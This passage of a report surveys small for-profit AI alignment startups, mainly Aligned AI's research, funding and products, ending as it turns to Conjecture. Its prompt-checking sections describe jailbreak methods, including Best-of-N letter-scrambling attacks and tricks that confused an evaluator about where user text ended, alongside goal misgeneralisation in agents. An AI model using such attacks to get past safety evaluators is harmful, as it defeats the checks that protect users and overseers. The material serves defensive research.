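# Small venture-backed AI alignment startups and their search for customers

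## What these companies are and why they took venture money

An AI alignment startup is a for-profit company that hopes to sell the results of research into making AI systems do what people intend. Most organisations in the wider field of AI safety are non-profits, as *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) points out. Much of the remaining work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2022, a number of small companies have raised money from investors, spent it on research, and looked for customers for the results. This report covers seven of them: Aligned AI, Conjecture, Encultured AI, Leap Labs, Tilde, Guide Labs and Softmax.

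### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with experts who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, illustrates the difficulty with a racing game. A program told to maximise its score may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, without getting further along the course. The designers wanted it to race, and the score was a poor measure of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal misspecification.

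A related failure can occur even when the reward is right. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one intended. Suppose the coins on every training track lay along the road to the finish. A program rewarded for finishing could learn to chase coins, and on a new track with all the coins in one corner, it would drive skilfully to that corner instead of the finish. Aligned AI built its first agenda around failures like this.

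Interpretability research explains a model's outputs by what happens inside it. If a chatbot tells a student that a weak essay is excellent, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model misjudged this essay or would praise any essay. Someone who could read the model's internal activity might be able to tell. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a step toward this. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to sycophantic praise, and phrases such as "a generous and gracious man" strongly activate it.

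A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. To find patterns in these numbers, researchers first tried to interpret them one neuron at a time. This method fails because a single neuron may respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. That is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many of them.

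A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break this mixed activity into many features, few of them active at once. It takes a list of activations, z, and rewrites it as a much longer list, h, in which nearly every entry is zero. From h it then builds an approximate copy of the original, ẑ. In the basic design, which Shu and colleagues set out, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

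‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term grows with the error in the copy, and the second grows with the total activity of the features, weighted by α. A higher α leaves fewer features active, which makes each one easier to name but the copy less accurate. The language model stays frozen. Researchers then label a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most, or by intervening on it and observing how the model's behaviour changes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes both methods.

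This approach has two weaknesses for a company that wants to sell explanations. The copy of the model's activity is never exact, so some of that activity goes unexplained, and the labels are people's interpretations of what a feature seems to do. One way around these problems is to build an inherently interpretable model, as Guide Labs did. Such a model is designed and trained from the start so that its outputs can be traced to readable parts.

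### Which companies, and whose money

All seven companies are small and for-profit, got at least some of their money from investors, and began with an agenda in alignment or interpretability. Aligned AI wanted systems to apply concepts correctly in situations their training data did not cover. Conjecture ran alignment research alongside commercial software. Encultured AI and Leap Labs moved from alignment research towards medicine and science. Tilde treats interpretability as a way to build better models, and Guide Labs sells a language model built to be interpretable. Softmax, which studies how agents might come to share goals as peers, turned to a platform for game-playing agents.

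Not all of these companies are clearly venture-backed. Strictly, venture capital comes from a fund that invests other people's money in shares it aims to resell at a profit. Companies in this field also get money from wealthy individuals worried about AI, philanthropic funds and grant programmes, sometimes in exchange for shares, and a small private company does not have to disclose who funds it. Aligned AI and Encultured AI are the doubtful cases because, although both are for-profit, neither has a clearly documented investment from a venture fund.

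### How venture funding works

A venture investor gives a company cash in exchange for shares. The company doesn't have to repay the money or pay interest. The investor profits only if the shares can later be sold at a higher price, usually because a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock market.

A hypothetical startup sells 20% of its shares for $9 million in a seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to investors. That price values the company at $45 million, including the new cash. If it spends $3.5 million a year and earns nothing, its runway (how long it can operate on the cash it has) is 9 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.6 years. The founders have to start raising the next round well before the cash runs out.

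Now suppose the company raises money twice more, issuing new shares that make up 20% of the company the first time and 25% the second. The seed investor keeps all its shares, but its stake falls from 20% to 16% and then to 12%. This reduction, caused by issuing new shares, is called dilution. For the remaining 12% to return 30 times the investor's $9 million, or $270 million, someone must buy the company for about $2.25 billion.

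Investors want thirty times their money because most of a venture fund's returns come from a small share of its investments, a pattern the consultancy AE Studio notes in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. If a fund put equal sums into thirty companies and twenty-nine of them returned nothing, the last would have to return thirty times its stake just for the fund's own backers to get their money back. So an outcome that founders might be proud of can be close to worthless for the investor. If the illustrative company sold for $60 million, the seed investor's 12% would come to $7.2 million, less than it put in (ignoring the common terms that let investors take their money out first).

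Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, concedes in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that a lot of good safety research might be profitable on a small scale without being a business that investors would back. He suggests it could be done in a non-profit, a small consultancy, or a loss-making division of a bigger organisation. A founder who takes venture money for it anyway accepts a target that the research may be unable to meet. One commenter under AE Studio's post also warned that many founders naively adopt the risk appetite of investors who hold a whole portfolio, even though the founders have only one company.

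When a startup's first plan cannot reach the target before the money runs out, the company usually pivots, which means changing its product, customer or purpose. It may also pivot because the plan has lost its appeal. Investors tend to regard pivots as normal, but if a company exists to pursue a particular research agenda, a pivot may end that agenda.

Some founders try to protect their company's purpose in law by registering as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter lets or requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. (The "B Corp" label is a private certification that creates no such duty.) Apollo Research took this form in January 2026 when it left the charity that had sponsored it, citing fast-growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). The form may offer limited protection. Carol's post *Don't default to nonprofit* otherwise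 recommends companies to people working on AI safety, but it finds few legal means of making such corporations put the public benefit first, though the form helps somewhat to shield them from investors. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, is more critical of the elaborate structures that some AI startups have adopted. Weiss (2026) finds that caps on investors' profits are often ineffective or easy to circumvent, especially when the investor has strategic reasons for holding the shares. Weiss's *Aligned structuring of AI startups* suggests that such arrangements may publicize a company's commitment to safety better than they enforce it.

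### Why found a company at all

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues for doing alignment research in startups, although this arithmetic seems to favor charities. It claims that investors will put money into a company that they would never give to a charity, so new startups increase the total funding instead of competing for the same grants. It also argues that a team that has finished projects together is valuable in itself, and that a field with many such teams can respond faster to new problems. Successful founders also become investors and advisers to the next ones.

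The third claim is that customers give founders useful feedback. Alignment as a whole is so large that a researcher may be unable to tell whether a year's work has helped, so AE Studio advises founders to pick a smaller problem and use customers' reactions to judge whether the work is any good. In a footnote to its post, AE Studio admits that this puts a layer between founders and their true goal, because customers' reactions reflect society's perception of reality rather than reality itself. It also expects most of these startups to fail, and bases its case on the few that succeed.

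There is some evidence that venture capital can supply more money than grants. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, put venture investment in AI at roughly $190 billion in 2025. One startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the biggest grantmakers in AI safety give away in a year. These figures show that investors want to fund AI in general, which is weak evidence that they want to fund alignment. Grants are smaller and can disappear. The FTX Future Fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, a fund launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and donors, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. That is around £450,000 each,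 enough to keep the illustrative company above going for a few months. Grants were capped at £1 million, and the institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

Carol compares a charity with a company numerically. Donors' tax relief gives a charity about 59% more money than it would have if the same money were taxed at 37%. Carol then assumes that a company might have an extra one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, which is an expected gain of 90%. The company therefore has the higher expected value, though by less than Carol's wording implies, and the result depends on that assumption.

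Most of these advocates have a stake in the answer. AE Studio sells consulting and hopes to incubate alignment companies, Mawby is building a safety company, and Hobbhahn's organisation now has a product team. Geoff Ralston, who argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety and profit don't have to conflict, runs a venture fund for safety startups. Having a stake does not make them wrong, but none of them gives a detailed example of an alignment company whose revenue from customers improved its alignment research.

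### The objection about customers

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, makes the main objection to for-profit safety companies in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*. She argues that having to please donors distorts a charity's work a little, but donors usually want to improve the world too, whereas customers mostly want immediate improvements to their own lives. A bank that buys a safety tool wants its chatbot to stop leaking account details this quarter, while the founders of an alignment company typically worry about whether much more capable future systems will do what people intend when nobody can check their work. Woods thinks more money does not help if it moves a company faster in the wrong direction, and she advises trying a non-profit first.

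AE Studio calls a version of this worry serious, namely that a company might perfect methods that work on today's models but fail on stronger ones. It answers that people can watch for the failure, and that seeing a method fail would persuade more people than a theoretical argument that it must. This answer holds only if methods fail gradually enough for people to notice, and AE Studio acknowledges in the post's footnotes that fast progress would make failures harder to detect and that working techniques could fail suddenly.

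Hobbhahn's reply is more developed. He is thinking of future systems that could competently complete, on their own, a research project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He expects them to have the same basic network design as today's models, trained at greater scale and on longer tasks. If so, tools for testing and monitoring today's models should carry over, or at least adapt faster than anyone could build new ones. He adds that some commercial problems closely resemble the feared ones. Access controls that stop a malicious employee also restrain a misaligned model, and a well-calibrated system for detecting one kind of failure can be used to detect another. A company could then learn from the many customers who have the ordinary problem and apply the lesson to the rare, dangerous one.

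Hobbhahn acknowledges that the argument depends on how much of the commercial work carries over to alignment. He says that anyone who thinks alignment is waiting for a theoretical breakthrough should reject it. He also describes how companies get "pulled sideways". A company that builds safety tests for frontier labs discovers that the labs will pay more for capability tests or training environments. Another finds the labs too small a market and drifts to ordinary business customers, without a clear explanation of why its work still matters for future systems. At each step, someone can argue that the extra revenue will fund safety research later. Sometimes that will be true, but he admits that it is really hard to tell when. He thinks monitoring is the best candidate for commercial work that also helps alignment, but notes that this has yet to be shown in practice.

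Mawby and Landes are less worried about mission drift, which they call "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was badly conceived. A company working on the wrong problem learns this when it fails to make sales, while a charity can continue for years as long as its donors stay convinced. A sceptic commented under their post that safety companies have a very bad record of keeping to their mission. The reply was that there are too few examples to call it a pattern, the strongest being Anthropic, which started as a safety company and now pushes the frontier forward. Small companies are a better test in one respect, because they have so little cash that pressure from customers affects them early. But from outside, a pivot that corrects a mistake can look much like one that abandons a good idea. The difference is whether the company's eventual product still depends on the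 research it was founded to do.

### Four kinds of buyer

The frontier labs are the obvious customers because they build the systems that alignment research is about. In December 2023 Eric Ho, a co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch who was then planning an alignment company, published a list of business ideas for the field. He thought labs wanted to buy evaluations, labelled training data, and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. He thought the market was small, with a high price per customer. The labs also have their own safety researchers, and a commenter under *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* asked why they would buy from a newcomer when they have better tools and more money. A lab might instead buy the whole company for its staff and discoveries, but a startup that hopes for this has a reason to stop publishing.

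Regulated businesses such as banks, insurers, hospitals and large employers have a different need: they must justify their decisions to outsiders. Ho gave the example of software that screens job applicants by telephone, whose choices would have to be explained, especially if someone suspects bias. He guessed that companies would eventually spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Hobbhahn similarly points to IT security, which makes up about 5–10% of the IT market. Both men are reasoning by analogy, and Hobbhahn acknowledges that the true share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy.

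Software developers who build products on other companies' models want those products to behave predictably. Ho's list includes several tools for them: software for managing tests, dashboards for monitoring a model in use, and a framework that restricts an AI agent to a fixed set of permitted actions. Demand for these tools is plausible, but they would likely face competition. Ho counted quite a few monitoring startups that had each raised $50 million to $100 million, as well as established firms such as Datadog that already had the customers. He also expected developers to monitor mostly mundane things.

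Scientists are the least obvious buyers, and their needs are the furthest from the original worry about AI. A model trained on medical or chemical data may pick up a regularity that no researcher has noticed, and interpretability offers a way to extract it in a form people can use. The customer is paying for a discovery and need not care about alignment. But a laboratory can run an experiment to test whether an explanation is right, which a bank's compliance department usually cannot do.

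## Aligned AI: from value extrapolation to bias measurement and prompt checking

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022, hoping to sell alignment to the many companies that build AI outside the frontier labs. Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, had worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Stuart Armstrong*, his profile on the OECD's AI site. Gorman told Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, that they met through a talk in which he argued that an AI will misjudge what people want if it judges only by their behaviour. They did research together before founding the company.

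The EA Forum wiki entry *Aligned AI* calls the company a benefit corporation. The British company register lists it as a private limited company, so any duty to consider a public purpose would have to come from its articles of association.

### A claim about nearly all of alignment

In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, an online question session with the founders in March 2022, Armstrong listed the beliefs behind the company. The main one was that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Value extrapolation means extending the human values an AI has learned in one setting to settings its training did not cover. Armstrong called it necessary because a capable AI will eventually face a situation unlike its training examples, and what it has learned about human wishes must carry over. He called it almost sufficient because an AI that did this well would draw the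 right conclusions even from incomplete or badly defined data about people. He also believed that the problem was neglected but tractable, and that someone would have to distribute the solution as well as find it.

Such a broad claim may only rename the difficulty. One reader of Armstrong's launch announcement, who had followed his work for years, complained that it never explained what new idea had made him think the problem solvable. Armstrong gave two reasons for his optimism. The problem felt central to alignment to him, as other approaches had not, so any progress on it would be progress on alignment in general. He and his collaborators had also developed some key concepts, which suggested that more progress was possible. Neither reason identifies a method, so the complaint stood until the company had experiments to show.

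Another commenter thought this was Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal idealises a person and then works out that person's values, while his own extends the features and concepts in one model of the world to another model. He said researchers could begin this work without knowing any human psychology.

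A third commenter asked how anyone would know the problem was solved. Armstrong compared the situation to the moon landing in 1968, when NASA had already solved many of the component problems and had good theoretical reasons to expect the rest to work. For value extrapolation, he wanted success in every case that people can test completely, success on the testable parts of harder cases, a strong theory of the extreme cases, and failed attempts to break the method. The commenter replied that alignment researchers were already aiming for most of this, that only the theory would be new, and that they doubted anyone could produce it.

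### The buyers Gorman had in mind

Gorman explained the choice of a company over a charity by recalling her conversations with Armstrong. She would ask how alignment research would get into real AI systems, and he would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar labs would build it in. "But what about everybody else?" she would ask. Aligned AI was meant to supply everybody else. She also hoped to recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their salaries.

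In the question session, someone asked why a business would pay for alignment if no law required it. Gorman compared the future product to computer-aided design software, which engineers use voluntarily because they want their bridges to stay up. AI companies would likewise pay to avoid the bad publicity and legal settlements that failures can bring. But design software relies on principles that engineers have already worked out, and Gorman said that Aligned AI was starting with research to develop the equivalent principles for AI. The company would have to fund that research before it had a product to sell.

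One reader of the launch announcement asked which systems the company could already align and roughly what it would cost to align a language model with 20 billion parameters. Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn. Another reader suggested selling alignment as part of a wider package of "trustworthy AI" services that also dealt with bias and privacy, because companies were already looking for those services and would not have to be convinced that they had a new problem. The company's later tools for measuring bias fit this advice, though it may not have prompted them.

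### How concept extrapolation works

Armstrong illustrated the technical idea with a hypothetical, very capable AI that is shown videos of happy people. Its trainers show it the videos because they want it to preserve a world with happy people in it. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should produce more videos. The second reading fits the training better, since the AI has seen only videos. Armstrong thought the AI would be safer if it considered both readings and pursued both goals.

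Concept extrapolation is the company's term for extending a concept correctly to situations the training data did not cover. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), by the founders and two colleagues, describes value extrapolation as the special case in which the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward. The method starts from labelled training data that two or more features fit equally well. The system then collects unlabelled examples from the new setting, where those features no longer occur together, and forms rival interpretations that match on the old examples but differ on the new ones. It either acts on a compromise between the interpretations or shows a person examples of each and has them choose the right one.

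Other researchers had already built something similar for classifying images. In Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), one network has several outputs, called heads. Training makes every head fit the labelled data, but penalises the heads for making predictions that carry information about one another on unlabelled data, so they learn different rules. A few labels from the new setting then show which head to keep. The number of labels needed to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ is

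m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where N is the number of heads and Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and 95% confidence, m comes to about 35. Choosing between rival rules is therefore cheap when the rules differ a lot, provided that one of them is the right one.

That proviso matters more in more complex environments. In March 2022, a questioner imagined an AI that learns people's preferences about chessboards in otherwise empty rooms and then goes outside. The questioner argued that even if the AI notices that the world has changed and alerts its overseers, they cannot review everything it sees or understand every concept it forms. Armstrong answered that an AI that knows human values are fragile would act much more cautiously. The thread contains no answer to the questioner's follow-up, which asked how long the AI should wait before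 acting, since it could always have missed some value, and whether it was supposed to be able to list every value people might hold.

### CoinRun and the ACE algorithm

Aligned AI tested its method on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other hazards, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

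This is goal misgeneralisation, and the definition that Aligned AI used makes it exact. Let R be the intended reward (for getting the coin) and R′ a different reward (for getting to the far right). Let E be the training levels and E′ the new ones. Write π for the agent's behaviour, and π(R) for the behaviour that earns the most of reward R. The agent misgeneralises if

on E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

on E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

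On the training levels the two rewards are identical, so no amount of training there can tell the agent which one its designers meant.

One remedy is to vary the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reproduced the original failure and found that scattering coins across only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But designers can use this remedy only if they know in advance which feature to vary. Aligned AI wanted an agent that could recover after training, without receiving any reward in the new setting.

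Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. As a baseline, they used a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The company's own agent used ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After training on the ordinary levels, it explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin.

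The researchers then tried two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the candidate whose image showed the coin. That agent trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 different levels.

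| Agent | Help with the new levels | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | Images without rewards, and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is high because a program that keeps moving right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compare how far each agent scored above the baseline, and the best ACE agent's margin was more than four times the standard agent's. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. After passing the coin, the ACE agent went back for it, as intended, whereas the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

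The comparison was not entirely even. The ACE agent had practised on levels with moved coins and the standard agent had not, and the test included no agent that practised on those levels while keeping the old goal. Extra practice might explain some of the gain, but not why the agent turned back. A person who already knew the goal also chose the correct reward, which was the hardest part of the task. The prudent agent had no such help, so its margin of about ten points is a better measure of what ACE achieved alone. CoinRun is also a small test, with only two plausible goals, both of which were among the candidates.

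There is little outside comment on the result. Armstrong and colleagues report in a footnote that an author of the original goal misgeneralisation study had used a different baseline but considered their scoring method reasonable. That opinion does not confirm the result. It is unclear whether anyone has replicated ACE's scores. Shah and colleagues had reproduced only the failure, before ACE's results came out. ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not enough of the algorithm for another group to rebuild it.

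Press coverage made the result look stronger than it did in the paper. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, cautioned that the result would have to hold up in real-world testing, but quoted only the founders. The article presented 59% as the previous best score, when it was the score of the standard agent that Aligned AI had trained for comparison. It also described ACE as checking for itself which goal fitted the new data, whereas in the paper a human made that choice and automatic selection was left for later work.

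Gorman suggested to Kahn that ACE could be useful in robotics and in moderating online discussions. Armstrong said that he had seen good progress with half as many new examples, and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero. The number of examples needed matters a great deal for a physical product. Kahn cites an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, after being trained on data that showed pedestrians only at crossings. A car that needed dozens of examples of people crossing elsewhere to correct this would not learn in time to prevent such a death.

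### A second model to check prompts

The company's first public tool dealt with a different problem: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Users found jailbreaks for ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, at the end of November 2022. On 6 December, Armstrong and Gorman (2022) proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a separate language model should read every prompt before the chatbot did. They told this evaluator to play Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI, and to assume that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. If the evaluator judged a prompt unsafe, the user would get an error message. Otherwise the prompt would go to the chatbot.

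In the founders' examples, the evaluator rejected a request for a poem about burglary and accepted a harmless question about the time. The founders had only limited access to ChatGPT and did not claim to have tested the idea thoroughly. They gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact version within a week, and a 70% chance that variants would still help make AI systems short of superintelligence safer.

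Commenters under *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* got prompts past the evaluator, often by making it misidentify where the user's text ended and its own instructions resumed. The founders replied that a better implementation could keep the two apart. Another objection was that the evaluator might just be stricter than OpenAI's own filter. OpenAI could also have made its filter stricter by lowering the threshold for blocking, but the filter would then have refused more harmless requests.

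The founders aimed the evaluator first at OpenAI or another chatbot maker. Armstrong had expected such frontier labs to build in alignment without the company's help. The founders also put the evaluator on GitHub, where anyone could copy it, and there is no record of a paying customer. The evaluator does not depend on concept extrapolation, because it forms no rival interpretations of a goal and relies on a general language model's existing ability to recognise dangerous requests.

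### faAIr, EquitAI and ClassifAI

The company next turned to bias, a problem that many businesses already recognised. The founders describe two tools in undated slides on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body. The first, faAIr, measures gender bias in a language model. In *Measuring and removing bias in AI*, Gorman and Armstrong define bias as a difference in the model's outputs when only the gender in the prompt changes, unless that difference is legitimate. By this definition, a model that suggests Sue as a name for a girl and James for a boy is not biased.

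Their example is the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late" and the question of who was late. In their illustration, the model gives the nurse a probability of 85% and the doctor 10%. Changing "she" to "he" lowers the nurse's probability to 5% and raises the doctor's to 90%. Only the pronoun has changed, so the shift measures how strongly the model associates each job with a gender. The founders averaged such contrasts over tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes) and found more bias in fiction than in text about work.

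EquitAI was meant to remove the bias. The slides compare its stories with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Both models continue a thriller about a professor called Julia who fails to get tenure. In GPT-3.5's version, a criminal blackmails her on a borrowed boat until the police save her. In EquitAI's, she travels to the Middle East to study a manuscript and has to uncover a cult's secrets. The stories clearly differ, but one pair cannot show how often EquitAI makes a difference or whether its writing gets worse in other ways.

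The likely buyers for both tools would be companies that run public chatbots or use language models to make decisions about people. Gorman and Armstrong thought similar methods could work for race, nationality and religion, and for image generators such as Midjourney. They also suggested policymakers could consider requiring companies to remove bias. Such a rule would create demand, though Gorman had argued in 2022 that the company's products would sell without regulation. No customer appears in the slides. Like the prompt evaluator, faAIr does not need concept extrapolation, because it only compares the answers a model gives to paired prompts.

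ClassifAI is another product name associated with the company, but what it did and whether anyone bought it are unconfirmed. The nearest published claim is a single sentence by Kahn saying that ACE had excelled on a test for detecting toxic language, which gives no score and does not mention ClassifAI. Moderation would be a natural use for concept extrapolation, because a filter can easily learn to react to words that often accompany abuse instead of to the abuse itself.

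### Prompt checking returns in 2025

In January 2025 Aligned AI tested the prompt evaluator again, much more carefully, this time against Best-of-N jailbreaking. In this attack, someone sends the same harmful request thousands of times with letters scrambled inside words, random capitals and altered characters, until one version works. In the research that introduced it, the attack succeeded with 89% of harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using up to 10,000 versions of each request.

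Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, responded by asking the evaluator about the same prompt several times. The evaluator reasons step by step and then answers yes if the prompt looks dangerous or looks like an attempt to trick the model, and no otherwise. Each yes adds 2 to a score and each no subtracts 1:

score = 2 × (number of yes answers) − (number of no answers)

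The evaluator blocks a prompt if the score is positive, which happens when more than a third of its answers are yes. With five evaluations, for example, two yes answers give 4 − 3 = 1 and block the prompt, while one gives 2 − 4 = −2 and lets it through.

The researchers tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked five times, and with a much smaller open model, LLaMa-3-8B-instruct, asked 25 times. Both blocked all 1,045 successful jailbreaks that the attack's inventors had published. Armstrong and colleagues also generated 795,000 altered prompts, 26,946 of which jailbroke LLaMa. As the evaluator, LLaMa blocked 99.8% of a random sample of 1,000 of these jailbreaks, although it had answered all of them as the chatbot. On 250 ordinary prompts, LLaMa raised one false alarm, about how to meet girls, and Claude raised none.

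Their explanation is that an attacker's prompt must be clear enough for the chatbot to understand and answer, but obscure enough for the evaluator to miss its meaning. They estimate that the defence makes this kind of jailbreaking about 500 times harder. In their own data, about one altered prompt in 30 jailbroke the unprotected LLaMa model. If the evaluator misses 0.2% of those, roughly one altered prompt in 15,000 would still succeed. The attack becomes harder for someone sending 10,000 versions, but it remains possible. The estimate is also based on only two missed prompts and assumes that attackers do not adapt. Nobody in the experiment wrote prompts to fool the evaluator, as the commenters had done in 2022.

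The LLaMa evaluator runs 25 times for each message, although the researchers found that about 12 runs would do nearly as well. At a rate of one false alarm in 250, a service handling a million ordinary messages a day would refuse 4,000 of them. Chatbot companies could still find the method worthwhile, and a small one could afford the smaller evaluator. But they would not have to pay Aligned AI, because it released the method as open source.

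In August 2025, Aligned AI announced a related preprint on Bluesky about "AI Chaperones", which use a language model to detect and prevent parasocial relationships with chatbots (Aligned AI, 2025). These are one-sided attachments like those viewers form to television presenters. Makers of companion chatbots would be the obvious customers, but they may also profit from users' attachment, and the company announced no buyer.

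### Money and present state

The only documented investment in Aligned AI is a small angel round, raised from individuals investing their own money. Kahn reported in September 2023 that the company had recently closed the $730,000 round at a valuation of $24 million, which gave the investors about 3% of the company. For a thirtyfold return, the company would have to be worth about $720 million, or more if later rounds diluted their stake. Kahn does not name the investors or mention a venture fund, and no other source confirms the amount. When a reader asked at the launch who was funding the company and how much it had, Armstrong replied about its location and his co-founder but not about the funding.

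Evidence of sales is weaker still. Gorman told Lev-Ram in August 2023 that the company had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service", but no customer appears in either magazine article or in the company's papers. If the company had employed five people at $100,000 a year each, the angel money would have lasted less than eighteen months, until early 2025. It was still publishing after that, so it probably had other income, lower costs or unpaid work from its founders.

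The founders incorporated Aligned AI Limited on 13 December 2021, according to Companies House, the British company register, where it is number 13798390. In May 2024 the register listed the company as active, with a registered office in Thame, near Oxford. Its latest accounts then ran to the end of 2022, and the next set was due by 30 September 2024. Active status means that the company has not been dissolved, but doesn't show whether it has staff, revenue or customers.

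In early November 2025, Aligned AI announced a podcast, *Demystifying Technology*, in which Gorman discusses topics including AI companions and the secrecy of technology companies. Its last known post, on 11 November, is about OpenAI's spending. In June 2026, *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, a paper by other researchers, cited the chaperone preprint. Whether the company was still trading by then is unconfirmed.

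## Conjecture: alignment research alongside commercial software

Connor Leahy, Sidney Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in early 2022 to do alignment research and sell software. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, an open research collective that trained large language models and gave them away. Alfour had run a firm that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Conjecture (2022) named its backers when it introduced itself that April, which Aligned AI had not done at its launch. They included Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the investor Daniel Gross; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed seven months later.

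Conjecture's backers include wealthy individuals and Plural, a European venture firm that lists the company as an investment by its partner Ian Hogarth. Hogarth expected alignment to become a key feature of advanced AI because people would choose the better aligned of two otherwise equal models. But Conjecture might never have an equal model to offer, because it had promised not to push the frontier of what models can do.

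The amount these investors paid is uncertain. A total of about $25 million is often repeated, but no first-hand source confirms it, and neither Conjecture nor Plural gave a sum. Two anonymous critics who reviewed the company in 2023 put the total at roughly $10 million, raised in 2022 mostly from commercial investors, and knew of no later round. They cited no document, but Conjecture did not correct the figure in its published reply.

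The founders' reason for choosing a company over a charity differed from Gorman's. They wanted to raise money quickly and stay free to spend it on research. They argued that a company that appeals to many investors can pick the ones who support its mission, and they kept complete control. They had not yet decided what to sell. In a note to the forum version of *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, they suggested selling access to useful models, interpretability tools or a finished online service, and said they could be profitable without building more capable models than anyone else. But founders can choose among investors only while several want to invest, and Conjecture's next fundraising went badly.

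### Simulators and polytopes

The first research programme had a theoretical side and an experimental one. On the theoretical side, Conjecture's researchers proposed that a language model trained only to predict text is better understood as a simulator than as the goal-pursuing agent imagined in much earlier writing on alignment. Such a model continues a doctor's letter as a doctor might and a fraudulent email as a fraudster might. The researchers called these characters simulacra. On this view, the characters' aims do not belong to the model, and someone worried about a dangerous output should ask which character the prompt led the model to simulate. Further training by reward can still make a model more like an agent, so the theory fits best before that training.

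Conjecture's experimental work was on interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It planned to locate and edit the facts a model has stored, and to train one language model to label the neurons of another. Its main early result addressed the problem that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. In many networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region, or polytope, within which the network behaves like a single linear formula. The researchers proposed analyzing polytopes instead of neurons, and found that polytopes mixed fewer unrelated meanings than neurons did.

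Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator meant to help independent researchers develop radically new approaches to alignment. The company kept its work secret by default, in case a result helped someone build dangerous systems, and required all employees to follow a written policy on such information.

### The company's verdict on its first eight months

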